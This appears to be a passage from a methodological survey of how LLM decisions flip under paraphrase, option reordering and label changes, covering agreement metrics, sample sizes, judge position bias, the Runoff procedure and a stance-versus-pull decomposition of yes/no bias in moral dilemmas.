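The last figure rises as the investigator adds orders. Output consistency, which *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines as the share of inputs that get identical answers under every template, can only fall as the number of templates grows. Two values of either measure are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of versions.

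Pairwise agreement avoids this problem. It is the share of all pairs of versions in which both lead to the same choice. If ten paraphrases split 7 to 3 between Wilson and Harris, 24 of the 45 pairs match, which is 53%. An average over many decisions can still mislead, because 90% agreement might mean that every decision flips occasionally, or that a fifth of the decisions are coin tosses and the rest never change.

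Raw agreement is also high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. If a model says yes 90% of the time under each of two wordings, the answers will match 82% of the time even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of 0.44 here. Correcting for chance can also reverse a comparison. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, yes-or-no grades matched across prompts more often than grades on longer scales did, but they agreed less after this correction.

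### Sensitivity scores and accuracy

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a measure called PromptSensiScore. Each answer gets a mark Y, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or a quality rating between 0 and 1 if there is no right answer. For each question, the score S is the average difference in marks between two prompts:

S = (sum of |Y(p) − Y(q)| over all pairs of prompts p and q) / (number of pairs)

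PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs, so one wrong answer among the 12 gives S = 11/66 (0.17), and an even split gives the maximum, 36/66 (0.55). The paper generally treats a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. But if 18% of the questions split evenly and the rest never changed, the score would be 0.098, and the model would qualify as robust even though nearly one question in five depended on the prompt.

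The score compares marks rather than choices, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another. It is also hard to apply to Wilson and Harris, because perhaps neither is the right answer, and a quality rating would have to come from a judge whose own ratings might depend on the wording.

Accuracy is even less informative about individual decisions, though benchmarks mostly report it, as *POSIX* (2024) points out. In *SecJev*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) paraphrased 1,400 questions for a family of models that make computer-security decisions. The largest model's accuracy barely moved, from 90.71% to 90.64%, because 25 correct answers became wrong while 24 wrong answers became correct. The changes were concentrated in certain tasks. When the model judged whether someone had manipulated a vehicle's messages, 23 of 100 answers changed, but accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

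Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often the two answers agree and how often both are correct. The difference between these rates is how often the model gives the same wrong answer twice, which would count in its favour if they reported only the flip rate.

### Flips that come from reading the answers

A program or a second model often has to extract the choice from what the model wrote, and its mistakes look like flips. If it misreads 3% of answers to a two-option question, a decision that never changes will appear to flip in 5.8% of the pairs of answers compared.

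The effect can be much larger than that. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probabilities it gave the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point. A margin calculated from the probabilities of option letters can also be unreliable, because if a template leads the model to answer "(1)", the probabilities of "A" and "B" are little evidence of its choice.

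Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artefact of scoring. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual answers. In their check, people read the answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions at least one of the 12 prompt templates changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. A question counts even if only one template changed the result, and only a baseline from rerunning identical prompts could show how many of the changes came from the wording.

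An investigator should therefore check a sample of extracted answers by hand, and the sample must be large if the flip rates are low. In their main experiment, Chandak and colleagues used a second model to extract the recommendations, and a reviewer agreed with it on all 50 responses sampled. That result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. For the paraphrase test, they made the models answer in a fixed format, which removed the need for extraction, but they warn that this may cut the model's reasoning short and alter the decision.

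### How many runs it takes

Suppose a model chooses Wilson in 52% of runs, and the investigator wants to distinguish this from an even split. Two conventions set the standard of proof. At the 5% level, a truly even split will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. With 80% power, the investigator will detect a real preference of the stated size four times in five. The number of independent runs required for a true rate p is approximately

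n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.52, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)² = 1.96 and the denominator is 0.02² = 0.0004, so n is about 4,900 runs. Stronger preferences require far fewer.

| True share of runs for Wilson | Equivalent margin | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | about 50 |
| 60% | 0.41 | about 190 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 52% | 0.08 | about 4,900 |

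With ten runs, only a split of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 is significant at the 5% level, and a model that chose Wilson 70% of the time would produce such a split only about 15% of the time. A reported lack of preference therefore often means that there were too few runs to find one. Readable scores remove the need for most of these runs, because a single pass gives the 52% directly, although only for that wording and order.

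The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same paraphrase tend to resemble one another. Suppose the 4,900 runs consist of ten paraphrases with 490 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same paraphrase is 0.05. The standard correction divides the total by 1 + 489 × 0.05, or about 25, so the runs are equivalent to about 190 independent ones. With 490 paraphrases and ten runs each, the divisor is only 1.45, and the runs are equivalent to about 3,400 independent ones. For a fixed total number of runs, it is therefore better to use more paraphrases than to repeat each one more often.

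Repeats at temperature 0 are the extreme case. They differ only through rounding, so the correlation is close to 1 and a thousand repeats provide little more information than one. If all of them name Wilson, the investigator learns that the system reproduces its answer, but almost nothing about how close the decision was.

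## How often decisions flip, and whether flips are confined to close calls

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, flips were much more common in close calls, but many happened in decisions that were not close. These results only partly support the idea that every irrelevant change just adds a small fixed amount to one option's score. If that were so, flips would occur only in close calls, and a flip would be good evidence of a near tie.

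### Shuffled options in System One models

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test, on System One models. A System One model receives a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of permitted answers. Instead of writing text, it returns a probability for each answer after a single pass through the network. The company TypeSafe launched the first such model, Jev, in September 2026. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) notes that software acts on these answers without a person in between, and that Jev already scores job candidates.

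An ordinary language model can do the same job if an investigator reads the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on two tasks with 20 options each, identifying what a bank customer wants and which internet newsgroup a message came from. They asked 300 questions for each task, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. To measure how close the options were without any influence from their order, they also scored each option alone with a yes-or-no question and converted the 20 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

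| Probability of the leading option, judged alone | Answers that changed after a shuffle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | more than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | about 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

Closeness therefore predicts flips well, but about half of all flips happened on questions that were not close by this measure. The leading option had a probability below 0.9 on 142 of the 600 questions, and 38% of those answers changed, which makes 54 flips. On the other 458 questions, one option was clearly ahead when the model judged the options one at a time. Only 11.6% of those answers changed, but that makes 53 flips. The split was similar for Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, with about 35 flips below 0.9 and 31 above.

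Flips also became more common as the number of options grew. With two options, a shuffle changed about 5% of Qwen3-8B's answers on each task, and with 20 it changed 17% on one task and 19% on the other. The extra options also produced more close calls, as the share of questions whose leading option was below 0.9 rose from 7% to 24% over the same range.

Whether a decision flips depends on the strength of the influence as well as on how close the decision is. With 20 options, Gemma was unsure on 29% of the questions and Qwen on 24%, yet shuffling the options changed only 11% of Gemma's answers, compared with 18% of Qwen's. Huang and colleagues conclude that Gemma is less sensitive to order rather than more certain. A low flip rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's decisions are clear.

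The results of rearranging only the weak options also count against a fixed bonus for a favoured position. Even on questions where the leading option had a probability of at least 0.9, the rearrangement changed 10.7% of Qwen's answers. The three leading options kept their places and letters, so a bonus for first place or for the letter A can't have moved an answer from one of them to another. The arrangement of the weak options must have affected how the model compared the strong ones.

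Training a model specifically for such decisions doesn't prevent flips. Across five sets of questions, shuffling changed 5.3% of Jev's answers and 30.6% of Laya's, with six other System One models, including Torchcast 12B, in between. Torchcast 12B's developers had trained it on the bank questions, but shuffling still changed 11.7% of its answers to them.

### Runoff

Huang and colleagues used these results to design Runoff, a procedure whose answer can't depend on the order of the options. Suppose an employer has 20 candidates for one job. The model first scores each résumé alone. Runoff then keeps the smallest group of top candidates that together hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. If Wilson has 60%, Harris 35% and a third candidate, Taylor, 4.5%, Runoff keeps those three.

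Runoff then ranks the finalists by these probabilities and shows the model only their résumés, once in each rotation of the ranking: Wilson, Harris, Taylor; Harris, Taylor, Wilson; and Taylor, Wilson, Harris. It averages each candidate's log probabilities across the three lists and picks the candidate with the highest average. Neither step uses the order of the original 20 résumés.

On Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers, compared with 18.6% for a single list and 9.3% for an average over every rotation of the full list. Runoff's accuracy averaged 69.0%, between 68.3% for the single list and 70.3% for the full rotations. Its largest accuracy losses were on reasoning questions, where the shortlist more often left out the correct answer. Runoff also requires less computation than the full rotations when there are many options. With 20 options and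 four finalists, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 option entries, compared with 20² = 400 for the full rotations.

When Huang and colleagues applied Runoff to Jev, the flip rate fell from 5.3% to 0.9%. Jev can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, and changing how the order is handled cannot remove any flips this causes.

Runoff removes flips but not ties. If Wilson and Harris are equally good, it will select the same one every time, perhaps for a reason unrelated to merit. As with any rotation, most finalists keep the same neighbours, so any advantage from following a particular neighbour remains, though it no longer varies with the original order. Runoff guarantees that reordering won't change the decision, so someone judging the decision learns nothing from that stability.

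### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that the order of the answers affects the model's judgement most when the answers are close in quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) describes a test of this finding on pairs of scientific papers. A model compared each pair in both orders on 20 possible criteria. Its judgements were more consistent when human reviewers had given the two papers very different scores, but the link was weak. This is unsurprising, because the gap between reviewers' scores is only a rough guide to how far apart the model would rate the papers.

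A model's own margin can also be a poor predictor of whether its decision will flip. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small models judge 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed between 31% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the model. On a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47, so variation between runs does not explain the flips.

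They then tried to predict flips from the first verdict alone. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, a predictor based on the margin rated the flipping pair as riskier 52% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This margin came from a single order and followed some brief written reasoning, both of which make a margin less informative about closeness. A predictor based on the network's internal activations just before the verdict did better, at 62% to 85%, so the network contained some information about the risk of a flip that the margin didn't capture.

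Stronger judges flip less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 12% to 15% of those from the much stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. This would follow if more pairs were clear-cut for better judges, but also if better judges were simply less sensitive to position.

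Judges differ greatly in how strongly an answer's position affects their choice. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates three judges' preferences for an answer from their preferences for a position. DeepSeek and Qwen slightly favoured the second position, but their preferences followed the quality of the answers. Nemotron mainly preferred whichever answer came first, so its reversals are little evidence that two answers were close.

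Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared eight System One models with seven language models as judges. They swapped the order of the answers and added cues such as a fake citation or a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on the repeat from the flip rates. All eight System One models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, while the language models released in 2026 hardly did. Judging by the System One models' probabilities, most of the cues mainly flipped low-confidence verdicts.

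Emotional tone had the largest effect. When Lukassen and colleagues replaced the better answer with a version in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical System One model fell from 99% to 42%. If only close calls can flip, more than half of these verdicts must have been close, even though the models had almost always got them right. But the change in tone may have been relevant. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer and more coherent, and an angry rewrite could make it less so. The judges were told to ignore order, length and the assistants' names, but not tone, so a judge that marked an answer down for its tone could still have been following its instructions.

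### Reworded clinical dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues found that rewording clinical dilemmas had little effect on the decisions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average flip rate stayed below 9%, compared with a retest baseline of 3%. The amount of rewording accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates.

A statistical test that compares ranks found no difference between the paraphrases and the baseline. That doesn't rule out a few very unstable cases, which could raise the average while barely affecting the ranks. Each case also kept its two options in the same order, so the result doesn't show whether reordering them would change decisions.

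These dilemmas also show that a decision can be finely balanced on its merits without being nearly tied for a model. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but some of the clinicians think it has become disproportionate. Chandak and colleagues put all 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option got more than 70% support. Yet over ten runs of each dilemma, 11 of 12 models gave the same recommendation every time in at least half of the dilemmas.

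The models' answers also did not vary more on cases where the physicians disagreed more (the average correlation was −0.005). When the researchers stopped telling the models that they had to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options. The models may consistently rank some priorities above others, such as the patient's welfare above the patient's wishes, and so firmly favor one option in a balanced case. If so, flips show which decisions are close for the model, rather than which are hard for people.

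### Demographic questions with the options swapped

Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1.64 million decisions. Its main part used about 58,000 questions from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Each question is about a scene with two people or groups and has three possible answers, one of which is that the scene doesn't give enough information to tell. The researchers asked every question twice, swapping the first two answers the second time. The table shows the lowest and highest flip rates among the benchmark's 11 categories, such as age and disability, for some of the models.

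| Model | Type | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Von 1.3 | System One | 0.0% in every category |
| Jev 1.13 | System One | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | language model | 2.5% to 6.4% |
| Clef | System One | 5.4% to 9.5% |
| Laya | System One | 22% to 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | language model | 14% to 28% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | language model | 38% to 73% |

Von's design makes its answers to such questions independent of the order. Jev's rate is low, at least where the scene is ambiguous, because it answered 99.5% of those questions by saying the matter was unsettled, which left almost no choices between the groups to reverse. Rerunning ten of the 13 set-ups with the requests in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of answers, so noise explains very little of the flipping in those models.

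Eight of the set-ups reported a confidence for each answer. The researchers compared the average confidence of flipped and stable answers for each model on each set of questions. Flipped answers had the lower average in 79 of 82 comparisons. The typical gap was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are averages, so some very confident answers may still have flipped.

One model, Qwen3.5-9B, flipped on 40% to 67% of questions in thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but on only 18% to 27% with thinking turned off. Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the instability to the reasoning. But they did not rerun the thinking version on identical questions, so rounding, rather than the swap, might have caused some of those flips.

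Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning usually reduces the effect of answer position. They moved the correct answer through the four positions of each question in a general-knowledge test and recorded the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step cut the difference from 8.1 percentage points to 1.5, though for GPT-5.2 it stayed at 3.6. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode. Accuracy can stay level while individual answers flip, so these results don't directly contradict the audit. The tasks also differ. Reasoning can turn a close call into a clear one when there is a correct answer to find, but an ambiguous scene contains nothing that favours either group, and a chain of reasoning may rely on something arbitrary.

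### How much of the flipping comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues conclude that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring, which is a possible objection to these results. They blame log-likelihood scoring, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, and rigid matching, which rejects correct answers in unexpected words. They tested seven models on six benchmarks. On science questions, the ranking of four open models under log-likelihood scoring depended heavily on the prompt template, with an average correlation of 0.30 between templates. The correlation rose to 0.92 when another model compared the written answers with the correct ones. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave stable results without a model as judge.

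Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, add that log-likelihood scoring favors familiar wording. Rewording only the correct answers to a set of science questions raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points for a model with a billion parameters and 14 for two larger ones. Part of this gain arose because the method scored several paraphrases of each correct answer and kept the most probable one, so the correct answer had extra chances to be chosen. Still, two answers with the same meaning can get quite different scores.

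The objection applies most to the shuffling results for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, because Huang and colleagues read the probabilities of option letters. The flip rates for these two models may therefore be too high. But the System One models also flipped, and they are designed to return probabilities for the options, so there is no written answer to misread.

Other results are less vulnerable to misread answers. In the demographic audit, the researchers excluded the answers they could not interpret, but these made up at most 3.2% of any model's answers and can't explain flip rates of 40% or more. Qwen3.5-4B also answered 89% of questions correctly when the scene settled the matter, which would be very unlikely if the scoring regularly misread its answers. Shaik and colleagues used the judges' written verdicts, and the clinical phrasing test required models to answer in a fixed format.

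Hua and colleagues also varied only the template, which covers the wording of the instructions and the format of the answer. They didn't reorder the options, so their results are not evidence against order effects. Their conclusion that modern models are fairly robust agrees with the clinical study's findings on wording.

### What a flip shows about the margin

One question in the demographic audit describes a neighbourhood with a clear divide between its rich and poor parts and asks which group uses drugs. Laya answered "poor people" with a probability of 0.83. When the first two options were swapped, it answered "rich people" with a probability of 0.84. Its preference for the first-listed group was almost equally strong in both orders, which suggests that it barely distinguished between the groups. The decision was therefore probably a near tie, despite the high probability in each order.

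In Qwen3-8B, 7% of answers flipped when the leading option had a probability of at least 0.999, and these flips are harder to explain in this way. The order can't have inflated that probability, because the model judged each option alone. Some of these flips may have reversed a real and sizeable preference. But the options may also have been closer when the model saw them side by side than when it saw them separately, so these cases don't prove that decisions with wide margins flip. They do make it unsafe to infer a near tie from a flip.

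Counting more forced choices doesn't settle the matter either. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that you can't tell from such choices how often a judge would have declared a tie. Suppose a judge forced to choose between Wilson and Harris picks Wilson 60% of the time and Harris 40%. If it were allowed to declare ties, it might never do so, or it might declare a tie half the time, pick Wilson 30% of the time and pick Harris 20%. Its forced choices would be the same in either case.

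A flip limits how large the margin could have been only if we know how strong the influence was. If being listed first adds 0.2 to a candidate's log-odds and swapping the candidates reverses the choice, the better one was ahead by less than 0.2 on the merits, which is a close call. If being listed first adds 3, the better candidate could have been ahead by 2.9, which would give it a 95% probability of being chosen with the effect of order removed.

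## Separating a model's stance from the pull of wording and order

The strength of an influence is hard to measure by comparing two versions of a question, because the versions usually differ in several ways at once. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses that chose option B from 4.3% to 68.8%, but a single comparison can't show which part of the rewording caused the increase. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements were sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

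Answers to yes/no questions are especially hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on realistic moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models' answers, unlike the people's, showed a systematic yes–no bias.

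Suppose an employer asks a model, "Do you approve of hiring Wilson over Harris? Answer yes or no." A "yes" favours Wilson, but the model could also give that answer because it tends to use that word, choose the first option listed, or agree with whatever it is asked. One check is to ask whether the model opposes hiring Wilson over Harris. If it answers "no" to both questions, something other than the candidates may have influenced it, but the check doesn't show what.

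Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these influences with a crossed design, which varies each feature independently and tests every combination. (Huang and colleagues, who designed Runoff, carried out a different study.)

### Stance and pull

Let p₊ be the probability that the answer favours Wilson when "yes" means Wilson, and p₋ the probability that it favours him when "no" means Wilson. Then:

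z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, z, runs from −1 if the model always favours Harris to 1 if it always favours Wilson. The pull, b, is positive if the answers lean towards "yes" and negative if they lean towards "no". A model that says "yes" to "approve" 90% of the time and "no" to "oppose" 70% of the time has a stance of 0.6 and a pull of 0.2. A model that says "no" to everything has a stance of 0 and a pull of −1.

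Applying these formulas to the English counts in Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) changes how the result should be interpreted. Braun asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, such as whether they agreed, or disagreed, that a sentence was a definition, and concluded that in English the models leaned towards the word "no" whatever it meant. This conclusion came from comparing the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. That comparison works for "agree", where "no" means the second option, but not for "disagree", where "no" means the first.

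| Model | Chose the first option when asked if it agreed | Chose the first option when asked if it disagreed | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 41% | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 22% | −0.37 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 47% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 8% | −0.54 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | −0.15 | −0.02 |

Four of the models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. But Braun's prompts always printed "Yes" before "No", so the four may have leaned towards whichever word came first.

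### Crossing the order and the labels

To tell these possibilities apart, the investigator also prints the answers the other way round. This gives four versions of the question.

| Question | Printed answers | Answer that favours Wilson | Position of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | yes or no | yes | first |
| Oppose? | yes or no | no | second |
| Approve? | no or yes | yes | second |
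| Oppose? | no or yes | no | first |

When "yes" comes first, a lean towards "yes" and a lean towards the first answer add up. When "no" comes first, they work against each other. So:

word pull = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position pull = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

With reasoning turned off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.48 with "no" first. Its word pull was therefore about −0.70, a strong lean towards "no", and its position pull was about −0.21, a weaker lean towards the second printed answer.

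The word "yes" still always means agreeing with the question, so a model that tends to agree would look like one that favours the word. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for a tendency to agree or disagree with whatever the question proposes. To measure it, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied the question (approve or oppose), the meaning of the labels and their printed order, giving eight versions. If the model still tends to agree across all eight, neither the label nor its position can explain it.

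### Why the same pull decides only close calls

Huang describes how stance and pull combine with this formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which also converts the margin between two options into a probability. The model's stance, θ, and the strength of the pull, m, are on the same scale, from −1 to 1. Huang estimates θ from ratings instead of yes/no answers. A smaller s makes the answer respond more sharply to the stance, so a smaller lead is enough for a near-certain answer.

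Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. At θ = 0.05, a slight lead for Wilson, the two forms give σ(0.25 / 0.1) = σ(2.5), or about 92%, and σ(−0.15 / 0.1) = σ(−1.5), or about 18%.

| θ | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 18% | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The same bias that decides the close case has almost no visible effect on the clear one. In this formula, rewording the question reverses the more likely verdict whenever θ is closer to zero than m is, whatever the value of s.

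An investigator can also use the formula to examine a single decision. The margins in the two forms are 2.5 and −1.5. Their average, 0.5, is the margin without the pull (θ/s), and half their difference, 2, is the strength of the pull (m/s). The investigator can calculate both ratios from p₊ and p₋, but needs a separate measurement of θ to find m and s.

A separate measurement is also useful because a strong pull can make z misleadingly small. If θ is 0.3 and s is 0.2, a pull of 0.1 gives probabilities of 88% and 73%, so z is 0.61. A pull of 0.8 gives 99.6% and 7.6%, and z falls to 0.07. The stance is the same in both cases, but anyone looking only at z would mistake the second for a near tie.

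### Twenty moral dilemmas

Huang applied this design to 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide and tyrannicide, nearly all in Cheung and colleagues' wording. Each is a choice between an action that cost-benefit reasoning supports and one that follows a moral rule. A positive θ indicates a preference for the first. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations that differed mainly in the amount of reasoning requested, and collected 1.35 million answers. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet, which some models refused to answer.

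To estimate θ, Huang had each model rate how acceptable each course was and subtracted one rating from the other. Ratings of 7 and 4 out of 10 would give a θ of 0.3. The twelve rating formats differed in the length of the scale, its direction and the wording, for example asking whether a course was "right" instead of "acceptable".

The ratings were fairly consistent. For a given dilemma, the standard deviation between formats averaged 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while ratings across dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 units of the two-unit scale. The pull in the yes/no questions reached 0.91, but the contrast is smaller than it looks, because the pull is a difference between probabilities, and a modest shift on the rating scale can change a probability a lot. The fitted values of m allow a fairer comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5's word pull, one of the largest that Huang could estimate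 reliably, was 0.42 on the rating scale, about twice the spread of its ratings.

In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between ratings came from the format and only about 10% from rerunning the same question. Adding formats therefore improves the estimate of θ more than adding repeats.

Ratings may still have a bias of their own, although subtracting one rating from the other removes any general tendency to rate everything highly. Every format also used the same story and the same descriptions of the two courses of action, so loaded wording in a description would shift all 12 results in the same direction, and θ would include the shift. Eighteen dilemmas are too few to show how models behave on other kinds of decision, and the models may have seen these stories in training.

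### Two models with opposite biases

Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning showed the largest pull in the study. When "yes" came first, it answered "no" about 95% of the time, both when asked if it approved and if it opposed. With the labels A and B, its verdict attachment was only 0.04, which suggests that it leaned towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreeing. These figures come from incomplete data, because only 43% of the planned sets of matched yes/no questions produced a readable answer to every version.

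One objection is that two "no" answers in a close call could accurately report a tie, since a model with no stance might reasonably say that it neither approves nor opposes. But such a model should also choose the label that means "no" both times when the labels are letters, and Sonnet 4.5 did not. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning is another counterexample, because its word pull was close to zero even though nearly all of its dilemmas were close enough for a pull to show. Huang adds that models almost always committed to a course of action when they answered in their own words, but this is weaker evidence because at least one of the prompts told them that they had to decide.

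GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model also tested without reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. Its simple yes/no comparison gave a pull of only −0.08, so an ordinary check would have found little wrong. But with the labels A and B, its verdict attachment was 0.42. On average, it supported the cost-benefit course in 57% of answers when asked if it approved of that course and in 15% when asked if it opposed that course. Overall, it agreed with the question 71% of the time. Using 1 and 2, or plus and minus signs, gave almost the same result.

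The yes/no questions can't separate a tendency to agree from a lean towards the word "no", so the two could have cancelled out in Luna's answers. But when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned both towards agreeing and towards "I do", which doesn't fit that explanation well.

Luna's verdict attachment also depends on how the investigator reverses the question. Huang normally changed one word, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead replaced the whole question with one about the other course of action, the attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a word pull of −0.29 appeared. Luna's average stance changed much less, from −0.16 to −0.11. This suggests that its stance is more stable than any particular pull, though the same change brought the stances of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 closer to zero as their pull towards "no" increased.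 A strong pull would bring z closer to zero even if θ stayed the same. Rewording a prompt can also change what a model infers about facts the prompt leaves out (*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, 2024), so the two versions may not pose the same problem.

Reasoning reduced many of these pulls. When "yes" came first, a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens shrank Sonnet 4.5's combined pull from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 without reasoning to 0.22 at high effort, but its simple yes/no comparison hardly changed, so that comparison alone would not have shown the improvement. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Sonnet 4.6's position pull but did not clearly change its word pull. Requesting reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it happens. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

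Reasoning can also change the stance itself. On a dilemma about medicine, GPT-5.4-mini had a θ of −0.32 without reasoning, 0.03 at low effort and 0.67 at high effort. A stance measured at one reasoning setting therefore can't show what the same model would favour at another.

### What a small pull can mean

A low average pull may mean that irrelevant influences have little effect on a model, or that few of its decisions were close. The first explanation is plausible for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Seventeen of its 18 dilemmas were close enough for a pull to show, and its fitted word pull was −0.03. The uncertainty interval runs from −0.12 to 0.09, so a modest pull is still possible.

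Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, also had a small average pull, but only three of its dilemmas were that close. The fit suggests a strong lean towards "no" that didn't show when its decisions were clear. At an exact tie, the fitted pull would make it choose the cost-benefit course 23% of the time when "yes" meant that course and 77% when "no" did. With so few close dilemmas, this estimate is very uncertain.

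Huang treats the susceptibility of Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning as unresolved. Its s was about 0.03, so a lead of only 0.1 on the rating scale would give a probability of about 97% even without any pull. Very few dilemmas can fall within such a narrow range.

It is hard to predict which of a model's decisions will flip, even when its usual pull is known. Huang used the values fitted for Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers to ten new dilemmas before reading them. The predicted average word pull was −0.44, and the actual average was −0.49. For position pull, the predicted average was −0.37 and the actual average was −0.32; reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word pull and 0.39 for position pull. An investigator judging one decision should therefore run the crossed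 versions of that decision.

Those measurements can also go out of date. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position pull roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, although the model's identifier had not changed. A measure of its yes/no bias on the same questions stayed at −0.273. Only separate measurements could have shown that the change was limited to position pull.

### Decisions in the model's own words

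Another way to avoid the pull of words and labels is to have models describe in their own words what they would do. Huang did this, then had two other models classify each response as supporting one course, the other or neither. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both classified. Whenever they disagreed, one classified the response as supporting a course and the other as supporting neither.

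Huang collected these free-text responses for 21 of the 23 configurations and compared them with the ratings across the 18 dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the lowest was 0.77. The correlation with z from the yes/no questions was also 0.87. Sonnet 4.5's free-text decisions correlated at 0.84 with its ratings, even though it answered "no" to nearly everything in one yes/no format. This is good evidence that the models have a measurable stance despite their unstable answers, because the free-text questions listed no answer options that could influence the choice.

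Other work offers some support. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes consistently when the researchers reworded the question or replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue.

High correlations are less informative about close calls, however. They show that two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but the methods may still disagree on where the tie lies. If one method always scored 0.2 higher than another, the correlation would be 1, but the methods would give opposite verdicts on every dilemma that the lower-scoring method put between −0.2 and 0. The clear cases also contribute most to the correlation, so two methods could agree well overall and still give different verdicts on the closest dilemmas.

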